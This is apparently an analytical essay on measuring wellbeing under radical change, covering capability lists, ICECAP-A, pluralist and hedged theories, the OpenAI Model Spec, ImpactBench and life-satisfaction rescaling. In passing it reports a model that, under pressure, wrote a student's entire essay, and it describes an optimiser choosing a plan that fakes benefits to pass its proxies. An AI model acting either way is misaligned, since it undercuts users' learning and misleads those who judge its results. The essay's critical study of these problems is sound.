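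Such a list shows statisticians what to measure, but it may go out of date. Nussbaum's entry for life refers to living to the end of a human life of normal length. If a new therapy let most people live to 150, someone who died at 90 because they could not get it might, by that standard, have lost a great deal or nothing, depending on whether "normal" changed with the therapy. Longevity also raises a question about the wider approach, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives living to 200 as an example of something that is not a human functioning, and medicine could make that example obsolete.

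Nussbaum defends her list as open to revision and deliberately abstract, so that each society can work out the details. An entry such as "play" could apply to games that nobody has invented. But each society must still decide what an entry covers. Ratti and Graves note that social media has influenced how people think about personal relationships, and so what they take affiliation to be. Two governments could both keep affiliation on the list and disagree about whether citizens who talk only to AI companions have it.

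Sen refuses to endorse any final list of capabilities, and compares one to a "mausoleum". He thinks different purposes call for different lists, and public debate can reveal freedoms people had overlooked, such as the freedom from traditional family roles that feminist economists brought to attention. He also argues that lists need to change as conditions do. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and to worry less about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Since the internet arrived, access to it has become an important capability for all Indians.

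Sen thinks the weights have to change too. Food should take priority while people are dying of hunger, but shelter may matter more once they are well fed. A score with fixed weights could therefore become misleading even if it still included the right items.

Sen's position handles novelty better in principle, but statisticians have nothing to measure until a society has held the debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has never explained in detail how to choose the capabilities. He says only that people should "have reason to value" them, and scholars disagree about what he means. He could mean what people would value after proper reflection, in which case anyone applying the approach must predict informed desires, or what is valuable whether or not people value it, in which case they need an objective list. Either way, the approach has the same extrapolation problems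 as another theory of wellbeing.

Future people also can't join a debate about what to leave them. Sen responds by drawing on his work on famines. He says famines rarely affect more than 5% of a population and never more than 10%, so the victims could not win an election by themselves. But no independent democracy with a free press has had a famine, because public discussion makes other voters care about the victims. He thinks discussion could do the same for people who are not yet born. It might well make voters care about them, but journalists can't ask people who will live in 2150 what they lack, as they can with famine victims.

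A compromise would be to adopt a list like Nussbaum's and schedule the kind of public review that Sen wants. This would give officials something to measure between reviews and reduce the risk of an outdated list. It would work best for gradual change, since a review every ten years would be little use if conditions changed completely in two.

### Asking people what they could do

Even a society that had agreed on a list of capabilities would find it hard to measure them, because nobody can observe the options that people did not take. For example, if 60% of adults vote, the share who were able to vote could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, because those who stayed at home may have been unable to vote or uninterested.

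Researchers often measure functionings instead of capabilities because functionings are almost always easier to observe. This could be misleading if paid work declined. Suppose the share of adults with a job falls from 60% to 20%. Machines may have taken jobs that people still want, in which case people have lost an opportunity. Or people may have secure incomes and prefer to do other things, in which case they have gained several. Employment falls by the same amount either way. The problem would grow with abundance in general, because people with ten times as many opportunities would still have only 24 hours in a day, so what they did would reveal a smaller share of what they could do.

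The alternative is to ask them. ICECAP-A, a questionnaire for evaluating health and social care, has become a common way to do this. *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A* describes how Al-Janabi and colleagues developed it in Britain. They interviewed 36 people to find out what mattered in their lives, and then 18 more to settle the wording. This is closer to Sen's method than to Nussbaum's, since the list came from members of the public. It has five items:

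- stability, or feeling settled and secure
- attachment, or love, friendship and support
- autonomy, or being independent
- achievement and progress
- enjoyment and pleasure

*Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* explains that the questions use phrases such as "I am able to" and "I can have" to ask about opportunities. Each of the five questions has four possible answers, from no capability to full capability, so there are 1,024 possible sets of answers. Researchers convert each set into a single score, using weights based on the British public's preferences.

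Some evidence suggests that the wording works. *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* reports a survey of 418 British adults in which scores differed between health and socioeconomic groups as the researchers had predicted. The scores also tracked how free people felt slightly more closely than measures of health and happiness did. This support is modest because the advantage was slight and a feeling of freedom is itself self-reported, so someone who wrongly believed they had many options would answer both questions mistakenly. The scores also failed to distinguish people in more and less deprived areas, perhaps because an area's deprivation is a poor guide to the circumstances of the individuals in it, or because people in poor areas had come to expect less.

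If lowered expectations are the reason, the questionnaire has lost one of the main advantages of measuring capabilities. An option can be out of reach whatever a person believes about it, but someone who has forgotten about that option may sincerely report that they can have everything they want.

ICECAP-A has also been tried in changed conditions. *Braving the waves* used it in seven European countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, on the grounds that the disease and government restrictions were limiting people's ability to live as they wished. This was a sensible choice, because people under lockdown could easily compare their options with those of the year before. People who had grown up under permanent restrictions could not make that comparison, and might rate the same options much higher.

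Moving the questionnaire to another country has required changes even without a crisis. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* describes a Chinese version in which researchers replaced "love/friendship" with "kindness", although strangers can be kind to a person who has no friends. There were no Chinese weights for the answers, so the study used the British ones. Using them assumes that Chinese parents would trade independence against enjoyment at the same rate as the British public.

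The items are general enough to outlast many changes. None mentions a job, a school or the internet, for example. But they combine things that go together in the lives of the people interviewed. According to *Are Quality-Adjusted Life Years a Good Proxy Measure of Individual Capabilities?*, autonomy in those interviews meant being one's own person and not being a liability to others. Today, a person who needs help with washing and dressing usually depends on a relative or a paid carer, and may feel like a burden. If machines provided that help, the person could need it every day without burdening anyone, and it would be unclear how they should answer a question about whether they can be independent.

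## Hybrid and pluralist targets

Capability theorists tend to decide which opportunities matter by borrowing from desire theories or objective lists. Some philosophers combine both into one target. A theory can require that a thing be both good and wanted, or count several goods separately. People who are unsure which theory is true can also divide weight among several.

### Requiring that a thing be both good and wanted

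In 1984 Parfit suggested, without endorsing it, that something might benefit a person only if it is worth having and the person also wants or enjoys it. Shelly Kagan later explored a version called "enjoying the good", on which the enjoyment must be a response to whatever makes the thing good. On this view, the man who counts blades of grass gains nothing because what he enjoys isn't worth enjoying, and neither does someone who has knowledge and achievements but is miserable about them.

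Requiring that something be both desired and on a list of goods prevents some errors that either requirement would allow alone when conditions change. If an AI system made people delighted to be addicts, a measure of desire would record a benefit, but the joint measure would not, because addiction is not on the list. If having a job stayed on an official list after jobs had stopped doing anything for people, a government could not count pushing unwilling people into work as progress. The joint requirement suits a planner who fears doing harm more than missing an opportunity.

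The drawback of a joint measure is that it at first leaves out goods nobody foresaw. If people learned to share memories directly and loved it, the measure would record no benefit until somebody revised the list.

Suppose a planner has one proxy for whether an outcome is good and another for whether people want it. Of the outcomes that are neither good nor wanted, 20% pass each proxy by mistake. If the errors are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% pass both. If the same outcomes pass both proxies by mistake, the figure is still 20%, the same as with one proxy. Requiring outcomes to pass both proxies can also increase wrongful rejections. If each proxy wrongly rejects 20% of the outcomes that are both good and wanted, and the errors are independent, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% pass both and the planner loses the other 36%.

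Even the 4% figure understates the error, since it covers only outcomes that are bad on both counts. Violin lessons for a child who hates them may be good but unwanted. Outcomes like this correctly pass the first proxy 80% of the time and wrongly pass the second 20% of the time, so 16% of them pass both.

Errors are likely to coincide when both proxies depend on the same belief. An AI companion might convince a lonely man that it loves him. He then reports in one survey that he has a close friend and in another that he has the love he wanted. If the companion feels nothing, and friendship requires affection, both answers are wrong for the same reason. Replacing one of the surveys with an examination of how the companion works would help more than adding a third survey.

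An optimiser makes this worse because it searches for plans that pass. If it considers 100 bad plans, and each has an independent 4% chance of passing both proxies, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.96^100, or about 98%. Adding the second proxy reduces the expected number of bad plans that pass from about 20 to about four. But one is enough for the optimiser to choose a bad plan if it picks the passing plan that uses the fewest resources, because faking a benefit often takes fewer resources than providing it.

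### Letting either one be enough

The philosophers Steven Wall and David Sobel reject the joint requirement. They assume that some things are objectively good for people. They argue that these things can benefit someone who doesn't care for them, and that something with no objective value can benefit someone who likes it.

Wall and Sobel's clearest case of the second kind of benefit is taste. Nobody has a reason to prefer one flavour of ice cream to another, yet people are better off eating the one they like. By contrast, they argue that a violinist who develops her talent and her ear benefits even if she never enjoys playing. They accept that she would benefit more if she enjoyed it, and that some goods, such as friendship, require enjoyment.

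They also deny that Kagan's view is really a mixture. On his view, a person's attitudes add value only when they respond correctly to something already good, so their value derives from the value of that thing. To contribute value of their own, attitudes must sometimes benefit a person even when nothing about their object calls for them.

Parfit allowed this for sensations but not for desires in general. He argued that if informed desires gave people reasons, then all of them would, including a desire for future agony. Since that is absurd, none do. Wall and Sobel reply that this only refutes theories on which desire is the sole source of value. In a mixed theory, the badness of agony can stop a desire for it from giving reasons without affecting other desires. They therefore count a desire if the person is accurately informed about its object and it doesn't conflict with objective values.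 They even count the grass counter's desire. They think a caring adviser would rather he counted grass with desire than with indifference, though his time might be better spent on something else.

This theory works well in new conditions. A new pastime counts as soon as informed people want it, without a revised list, and friendship still counts if people stop wanting friends. The theory works less well when desires are manufactured. If a system made someone want to line up pencils, and that person knew exactly what pencils are, it would apparently create a small benefit each time. Wall and Sobel leave open whether a conflicting objective value cancels a desire, outweighs it or only reduces its importance, and a measure would need a rule for that.

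If we set such conflicts aside, the same two proxies can serve either theory. The table assumes 20% errors in both directions, all independent.

| Outcome | Passes both proxies | Passes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Neither good nor wanted | 4% | 36% |
| Good or wanted, but not both | 16% | 84% |
| Both good and wanted | 64% | 96% |

Under the joint theory, nothing in the middle row counts as a benefit, while under a theory on which either component is enough, everything in that row does. Judged by its own theory, each measure therefore has a 16% error there. In the other rows, the joint measure misses 36% of the clearest benefits, and the looser measure counts 36% of worthless outcomes as benefits. A planner facing irreversible decisions might prefer the joint measure for that reason alone, but that preference has no bearing on whether the violinist benefits.

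### Counting several goods separately

Pluralists about wellbeing score each good separately and don't let a low score on one cancel the others. Their best argument under radical change is that separate scores show when goods that used to rise together no longer do. If mood implants became common, average mood would go up and time with friends might go down, but a single score that combined the two could stay the same.

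*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should pursue this kind of target. Its authors include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that most AI safety work steers models away from known failures, which leaves a large range of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". They would add the aim of helping people flourish, and suspect that a model with this aim would also be less prone to faults like flattery, which developers now tend to fix one at a time.

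They include life satisfaction, health, close relationships, meaning and virtue in their account of flourishing, and decline to choose a single idea of the good life. Together, these goods draw on desire theories and objective lists. They also want people to keep deciding how to live their own lives, a concern close to Sen's. A system should represent these goods and the trade-offs between them, and individuals and communities should decide which ones it pursues. Some users might want a model that just follows instructions, while others might authorise one to hold them to their long-term goals.

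Laukkonen and colleagues present this as a research programme, so there are no results to judge it by. It is attractive in new conditions because people can change the target as their lives change. But if users set the target, it shares the main weakness of desire theories, because a system that influences what users value will influence its own instructions. A broad target can also be incomplete. A good that nobody has thought of has no score, and there are proofs that optimising a measure can reduce the goods it omits.

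### Dividing weight among theories

A person can believe that exactly one theory is true and still use several, because they don't know which. The usual method is to multiply each theory's verdict by the probability that the theory is correct and add up the results:

V(*x*) = Σ *p(T)* × *v*(*x*, *T*)

where *p(T)* is the probability of theory *T* and *v*(*x*, *T*) is the value of option *x* if *T* is true.

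Suppose a government puts 40% on hedonism, 30% on a desire theory and 30% on an objective list. It can subsidise mood implants or shorten the working week.

| Option | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood implants | 10 | 2 | −8 | 2.2 |
| Shorter week | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The shorter week wins even though the most likely theory strongly favours implants. Hedging is attractive when theories that agree about ordinary life disagree about radically new conditions, because it tends to favour options that are decent on every theory over options that are wonderful on one and terrible on another.

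These weights also mean something different from a pluralist's. A pluralist's weight for friendship is how much friendship contributes to a life, which might change once machines provide for everyone, as Sen would expect. The 40% for hedonism reflects how convincing the arguments for hedonism are, so the end of paid work is no reason to revise it unless the new conditions also lead to new arguments.

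The theories have no common unit. Hedonism doesn't specify how many points of pleasure equal one point on an objective list. If we double the hedonist scores, implants score 6.2 and the shorter week 4.2, and the decision reverses. We could rescale each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the available options, but then adding a new and extremely pleasant drug would shrink the differences between the older options' hedonist scores. The Human Development Index's health score has the same fault.

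Large numbers are a further problem. If someone gives only a 1% chance to the view that pleasure simply adds up, and a long enough oyster life is worth a million points on that view, they have to give the oyster 10,000 points, which would swamp everything else in the calculation.

Giving each theory votes in proportion to its probability avoids both difficulties. The shorter week is better according to the desire theory and the objective list, so it wins by 60 to 40 whatever units the hedonist uses. However, voting ignores how much is at stake, so two theories on which an option is slightly better could outvote a third on which it is catastrophic.

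### OpenAI's five values

AI developers already have to combine values. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Spec is not a theory of wellbeing, but it raises the same problem of extrapolation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

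OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, which puts its Model Spec closest to a desire theory, though with firm safety boundaries that users can't remove. A model need not obey literally and may, for example, point out that a user will probably regret sending an angry email. But OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants (thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes the passage at length). The model can predict what the user would decide on reflection, but must not treat that prediction as a decision the user has made. Theories that define wellbeing by the wishes of a fully informed adviser depend on such predictions, so OpenAI has avoided a measure that nobody could check.

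OpenAI gave a reason for this restraint before the update. *Our approach to the model spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale.

The five values often conflict, as thezvi points out, and many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what a model should do in a hard case. When OpenAI does settle a conflict, it relies more on rules about whose instructions count than on weighing goods. In one example, a user asks the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, then later asks for a lava cake. OpenAI says the model should remind them of the earlier request, then order the cake if they explicitly override it. thezvi thinks people should be able to make such requests harder to override.

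The rule that a later instruction overrides an earlier one is simple and respects people who have changed their minds, but it would work badly if a machine had caused the change. The model's other values, such as minimising harm and supporting human agency, would then have to protect that person. The Spec is also an aspiration, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect it.

### How much the weights matter

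*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a large-scale example of people counting many goods and then wanting a ranking. It tests AI models on 809 metrics from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks. Some metrics describe helpful behaviour, such as asking guiding questions, and others harmful behaviour, such as undermining a user's relationships. The researchers ran each metric on ten models in three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, for a total of 48,540 conversations. One AI system played the user and another judged the result. Models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%.

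Separate scores were useful here. A student asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay. A measure of satisfied requests would have counted this as a success, even though the student lost the chance to learn. Learning was the weakest area for the ten models as a group. They showed the helpful behaviours in 45.9% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in only 16.3%.

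To rank the models, however, the researchers had to combine the metrics. They first counted every conversation equally, then tried counting every benchmark equally. The order for helpful behaviour stayed the same, but the order for avoiding harm changed:

| Model | Harm avoided, conversations equal | Harm avoided, benchmarks equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
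| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

These shifts were modest, and the best and worst models kept their places. More uneven weights would change the ranking much more. GLM-5.2 came ninth of ten for helpful behaviour overall but first on a benchmark of support for creativity, so someone who cared mainly about creative work would pick it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues conclude that such rankings nearly always depend on judgements about what matters most.

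The rankings are also based on how models behaved towards simulated users, so they don't measure effects on real people's wellbeing. The AI judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But experts judged that the example conversations properly tested a metric in only 20 of 33 assessments.

If a critic of pluralism takes the changing order as a reason to prefer a single measure, the pluralist can answer that a single measure also has weights, 100% for one good and nothing for the others. Weights can also arise without anyone choosing them. ImpactBench's Stanford Taxonomy benchmark has 109 metrics for harmful behaviour and its emotional dependence benchmark has 12, so counting conversations equally gives the first about nine times the influence of the second. Claude Sonnet 5 avoided the harms in the emotional dependence benchmark better than any other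 model, which probably helps explain why it rose when each benchmark counted equally.

People can object to the weights when they are visible. OpenAI applies this idea to individual users. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026), a model that helps someone compare job offers may rely on priorities they mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise warn that hidden values can make help paternalistic.

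Publishing the separate scores also shows when the weights matter. GPT-5.6 Terra came first for both helpful behaviour and avoiding harm, so it ranks first under any weighting, although its lead over Luna on helpfulness was too small to be reliable. The order of Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6 does depend on the weights, because Claude scored higher on helpfulness (73.0% to 70.5%) and Grok scored higher on avoiding harm (64.3% to 63.6%). Grok ranks above Claude only if avoiding harm gets more than 78% of the weight, and people can argue about whether that is reasonable.

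Visible weights can still be wrong, and weights that suited people's lives when they chose them may mislead after a radical change. Some decisions also can't stay open. For example, a company that combines several rewards to train a model has to choose a formula before the model's users can see its effects.

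## Whether answers about life satisfaction keep their meaning

Instead of fixing a formula in advance, a company could let people weigh the parts of their lives themselves. A question about *life satisfaction* asks someone to rate their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10, and leaves them to decide how much health, money or friendship counts. If people stopped caring about paid work, their answers could reflect the change without anyone revising a formula. Among countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, 85% of those with a national wellbeing framework already use life satisfaction, according to Prati and Senik's *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2026).

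The past seventy years offer a rough test of how this measure behaves when conditions change a great deal. At any one time, richer people report more satisfaction than poorer people, and richer countries more than poorer ones. But income per person in the United States almost tripled between 1959 and 2008, while Americans' average rating of their lives showed no clear trend. This contrast is called the *Easterlin paradox*, after the economist Richard Easterlin, who described it in 1974. A planner in 1960 who relied on comparisons between rich and poor people would have wrongly predicted a large rise in Americans' ratings.

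Some economists deny that there is a paradox, because they think reported satisfaction has risen. Researchers also disagree about particular countries. Prati and Senik list China among the exceptions to the flat trend, while Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, lists it among the examples of the paradox.

### Two explanations for a flat line

Easterlin's explanation is *hedonic adaptation*. As people grow richer, they come to expect more, and their feelings return towards the earlier level. The rival explanation is *rescaling*, in which people are happier but grade their lives more strictly because the best life they can imagine has improved too.

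Answers alone can't distinguish between the two. Suppose people's circumstances double over fifty years, and so does the best life they think possible:

| | 1960 | 1985 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Best life people think possible | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Happiness if people adapt | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Happiness if people rescale | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Answer to the survey | 6 | 6 | 6 |

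If people adapt, their happiness depends only on the ratio of their circumstances to their expectations. That ratio stays at 0.6, so their happiness stays at 6 out of 10 and they report it correctly. If they rescale, their happiness doubles, but they still report 6 because they rate it against a best life that has also doubled.

Prati and Senik write the difference like this, where *c* stands for circumstances, *a* for aspirations, *h* for the happiness they produce, and *f* for the step from happiness to a number on the scale:

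adaptation: answer = *f*(*h*(*c*, *a*))

rescaling: answer = *f*(*h*(*c*), *a*)

Higher aspirations reduce happiness under adaptation, but under rescaling they affect only the number people report. Both could happen together, which would put happiness in 2010 between 6 and 12.

### Asking Americans about five years ago

Prati and Senik try to recover the hidden series from a second question. From 1959, pollsters showed Americans a picture of a ladder, with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and asked which step they stood on now and which they had stood on five years before. If people remember the past well but rate it on today's ladder, the gap between the ratings people gave in 1959 and the ratings people later gave for 1959 measures how far the ladder has moved.

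In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average. In 1964, a new sample rated their lives of five years earlier at 5.92, which is 0.66 lower. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 of this gap to faulty memory. They interviewed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, and found that people understated their earlier rating by that much, even though their use of the scale could hardly have changed in that time. They treat the remaining 0.54 as rescaling, meaning a change in what people take each point on the scale to mean.

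In their model, a person with happiness *h* gives the answer

(*h* − *k*) / *d*

where *k* is how far the whole scale has shifted upwards and *d* is how far it has stretched. The data can't identify both numbers, so Prati and Senik calculate the series once with only a shift and once with only a stretch. The average answer in 1964 was 6.81. With a shift, that becomes 6.81 + 0.54 = 7.35 on the 1959 scale. With a stretch, it becomes 6.81 × 6.58 / (5.92 + 0.12), or 7.42. A reported gain of 0.23 points turns into a gain of about 0.8 either way.

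They link ten five-year periods this way. By 2008, when the series ends, satisfaction in the stretched version reaches 17.2 on a scale whose maximum was 10 in 1959, about two and a half times its starting value. In the shifted version, satisfaction roughly doubles. Both corrected series rise along with income and with an index related to the Human Development Index that includes democracy. That index grew by 50% over the period.

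Prati and Senik assume rescaling in order to build these series and don't measure how much of the flat line it explains. They think adaptation and rescaling probably both play a part, and they advise against concluding that American happiness more than doubled.

The size of the correction depends heavily on how accurately people remember their past satisfaction, because memory errors add up across the five-year steps. In the shifted version, the scale rises by 5.57 points over nine steps, after an allowance for faulty memory of 0.12 points per step (1.08 in total). Without that allowance, the gap is 6.65 points, or about 0.74 per step. If Americans habitually understate how satisfied they were five years ago by 0.74 points, faulty memory explains the whole gap and there is no rescaling.

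A two-week test can't show whether answers about life satisfaction keep their meaning. Prati and Senik argue that the average memory error stays the same over longer periods. To check this, they asked 557 people in Britain about their incomes one and two years earlier, and the average error was the same for both years. But income is easier to reconstruct than satisfaction, and the check covered only two years, not five. Prati and Senik also report that satisfaction still rises, though much less, if the memory error is 0.6 points per step.

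Easterlin had a different explanation for the low ratings people give their past. He thought people asked to rate their life as it was five years earlier recall their income at the time and judge it by their current standards. They would then underrate the past even if their happiness had never changed.

### A pandemic and a war

The correction can also lower the figures. In 2020, with much of the world under lockdown, average satisfaction in most countries was no lower than in the three years before, although rates of anxiety and depression rose by about a quarter worldwide. Germans reported slightly higher satisfaction than usual. But members of a German panel who were asked in 2022 to look back rated 2020 as clearly worse than earlier years.

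Hindsight might explain the German result, since by 2022 everyone had heard that 2020 was a bad year. The French data are less open to this problem because people compared 2020 with 2019 during the pandemic. France's statistical office asks about 1,800 people every quarter how satisfied they are now and how satisfied they were a year ago. Their current ratings put 2020 among the happiest years on record. After correction, satisfaction fell that year, and the scale either shrank by 3% or moved down by 0.23 points.

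Ukrainians' average rating of their life satisfaction was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. In Prati and Senik's corrected series, it fell by about two points. The invasion almost certainly affected people's satisfaction, so the unchanged average is good evidence that the answers can't be taken at face value. The two-point estimate is less certain because Gallup interviewed different people in the two years and did not include refugees abroad. If the people who stayed had been more satisfied than average before the war, they would remember a better 2018 than the earlier sample reported, even if nobody had changed how they used the scale.

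Memory may also work differently in bad times. Prati and Senik's *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, an earlier study of more than 60,000 adults in four countries, found that happy people remember more improvement than they reported at the time, and unhappy people remember more decline. This pattern would exaggerate the fall in Ukraine, and it is hard to reconcile with a constant memory error.

Prati and Senik have some evidence that their correction adds information. In panels that follow the same individuals, events such as marriage and unemployment explain at least 1.5 to 2 times as much of the change in corrected satisfaction as of the change in ordinary answers. Corrected changes also agree better with people's own statements that life has improved or worsened (a correlation of up to 0.60, compared with 0.34). This second result is weaker than it looks because an individual's corrected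 change comes mostly from subtracting the remembered rating from the current one, and people gave both ratings in the same interview in which they said whether life had improved.

Predicting what people do later is a harder test. In German data from the 1980s, corrected changes predicted who would marry or have a child in the following year better than uncorrected changes did. Neither predicted who would have to move because a landlord ended the lease. This is reassuring, because tenants could hardly have foreseen that a year ahead. People's comparisons with their own past therefore seem to contain information that the difference between two yearly answers does not.

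### Using life events as a fixed length

Harrison looks for rescaling without relying on memory, by comparing how much people's answers change after the same kind of event at different times. If losing a job hurts as much now as it did in 1991, but people's answers fall by less, each point on the scale must cover more happiness than it used to.

The data are about 650,000 observations from 1991 to 2022, from a German survey that questions the same people every year. Harrison estimated how much satisfaction changed in the year of five events: becoming unemployed, separating from a partner, losing a partner to death, starting a relationship and moving in with a partner. The estimates allow for people's age and for how common each event was in their region and age group.

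The effects of unemployment and of moving in with a partner clearly shrank. The drop in satisfaction from unemployment went from roughly 0.6 points to 0.3. The effect of a new relationship seems to have shrunk too, while the effects of separation and bereavement did not clearly change. Harrison's weighted average of the five effects fell by about 35%.

If the events still matter as much as they did, one point today equals about 1.5 old points (1 / 0.65). The recent German average of about 7.4 would then be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s. Harrison's estimate that people may under-report their happiness by up to 50% is based on this calculation. The estimate holds only if the points on the scale are also evenly spaced and a life rated 0 is as bad as it was before. If a life rated 0 were now worse by about four old points, happiness would not have risen at all.

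### Whether the events matter as much as before

If each point on the life satisfaction scale now covers a larger change in satisfaction, every measured effect should shrink, so the steady effects of separation and bereavement count against Harrison's interpretation. Harrison replies that few people in the sample lose a partner, which makes the estimate imprecise. For 2020 to 2022, the effect of bereavement could be anywhere from 37% smaller to 72% larger than at the start, a range that only just includes a 35% fall.

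That is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend on the other events. Starting a relationship and moving in together supply 58% of the weight in Harrison's average. Moving in with someone might matter less than it did in 1991, if couples now do it earlier and treat it as less of a commitment. Harrison considers such explanations ad hoc, but with only three effects shrinking, a separate social change could plausibly explain each one.

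Growing wealth might also cushion people against misfortune. Harrison tested this by letting the effects vary with income, and they still declined over time. This makes the cushioning explanation less likely, but Harrison acknowledges that it also weakens the case for the usual version of rescaling. If rising living standards lead people to rate their lives more strictly, accounting for income should have removed at least some of the decline. Harrison suggests that something else may be raising people's standards, such as comparisons on social media.

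The events may also change how people rate their satisfaction. Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, found in British data that unemployment and widowhood have particularly strong effects on how people use the scale. If someone who loses a job starts to give a higher score for the same level of satisfaction, their answer falls by less than their satisfaction does. If this tendency grew over time, it would produce Harrison's result even if nobody else's scale had changed.

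### Signs that people use the scale steadily

Other evidence suggests that the problem is smaller. Harrison reports that Prati and Senik argued in 2022 that people recall the course of their past satisfaction fairly accurately. If people both misremembered and changed how they used the scale, the two errors would have to cancel out for their memories to match their earlier answers. It is simpler to suppose that people remember well and use the scale consistently. However, the same study found the systematic errors described above, so the match is only approximate.

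Researchers have also asked people to rate the lives of fictional characters, to find out who grades strictly. Studies that correct for differences in strictness typically find modest effects, though long-running surveys rarely include such questions. Harrison also cites memory-based studies, including one by the economist Mark Fabian, that suggest about 10% of respondents rescale. When Prati and Senik asked Americans directly, 42% said their idea of the best possible life had risen in five years, 20% said it had fallen and 38% saw no change. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because people may notice that their standard has risen without applying the higher standard when they answer a survey.

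Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues have since interviewed 100 people in the United Kingdom about how they choose a number on the life satisfaction scale. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* reports that the interviews confirmed earlier work validating the scale. It also reports that many people never use the top of the scale, and that major shocks seem to change what the points mean. Someone who refuses on principle to go above 8 can report further improvement after reaching 8 only by changing what 8 means.

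Prati and Senik point out that in a 1978 study, people paralysed in accidents rated themselves significantly less happy than a comparison group did. The study is nevertheless often cited as proof that such people soon become as happy as before. The accident victims also rated their lives before the accident higher than the comparison group rated its own past. This may mean that their scale had changed, or that being in hospital made the past seem better.

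Another argument for a steady scale is that income, trust and good government have similar effects on satisfaction in very different countries. If the scale were more stretched in some countries than in others, these effects would look smaller there. This is decent evidence against stretching, but not against shifting, which wouldn't change the size of the effects. If a job raises people's happiness from 6 to 7 but the whole scale has shifted up by two points, their answers go from 4 to 5, which is still a gain of one point.

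*Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares two surveys that asked about life satisfaction in nearly the same words in 21 countries, and finds a correlation of only 0.56 between their country rankings. In the Global Flourishing Study, Egypt ranks near the top for life satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder question, although the same people answered both. The links between people's circumstances and their answers were more stable than the rankings. So a survey may identify what makes people more satisfied but still be a poor guide to how satisfied a country's people are or whether they have become more satisfied.

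### Whether reports of momentary feelings are safer

A person can say that they feel bad right now without comparing their life with the best one possible. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger therefore thought that rescaling, a change in what people mean by a given score, would distort ratings of life as a whole but not reports of feelings. In 2006 they found that circumstances had similar effects on both, and took this as a sign that there was little rescaling. But the effects would also be similar if the whole scale for life satisfaction had shifted.

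Experience sampling is probably less exposed to this problem, but people must still interpret the end points of a 0 to 10 mood rating. After childbirth, a woman might rate a headache 3 that she would once have rated 6. Asking only whether people feel more good than bad avoids the problem, because the answer depends on the neutral point and not on the worst pain they can imagine. But such a question ignores intensity, which matters to a hedonist like Bentham. It would also do little to test the corrected American series, which consists entirely of ladder ratings.

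### What a flat answer means on each theory

Life satisfaction can serve as a proxy for pleasure or for satisfied desire. *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* argues that researchers should not group it with measures of affect, because it lets people judge their lives by their own criteria, while affect measures come from the hedonist tradition.

For a hedonist, the flat line in reported life satisfaction is accurate if people adapted, since they feel no better than before. If they rescaled their answers, the measure fails by hedonist standards, because it missed a rise in pleasure.

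On a desire theory, whether flat life satisfaction scores are accurate depends on how people's wants changed. If Americans in 2008 wanted much more than Americans in 1959, and the gap between what they had and what they wanted was the same, the flat scores may be right. If they had only learned that better lives exist, without wanting those lives, they judged their own lives by a stricter standard, and the scores hid a real gain in wellbeing.

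Objective-list and capability theorists can largely ignore the dispute if they measure health, schooling or legal rights directly. Capability questionnaires such as ICECAP-A are an exception, because people also judge what they are "able to" do by their own standards.

### Training a model on answers from 0 to 10

In the example above, a model trained to predict satisfaction from circumstances by comparing people in 1960 would have learned that circumstances of 6 go with an answer of 6, and circumstances of 9 with an answer of 9. Given the circumstances of 2010, it would predict 12, or 10 if its developers had capped it at the top of the scale. People actually answer 6, so the developers would see a large error and retrain the model on recent data.

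Retraining would be the right decision if people had adapted. But if they had rescaled, the old model would have been closer to the truth about happiness, and the retrained model would miss fifty years of improvement. The new model would predict new answers better in both cases, so developers can't use that accuracy to tell whether retraining made the proxy better or worse.

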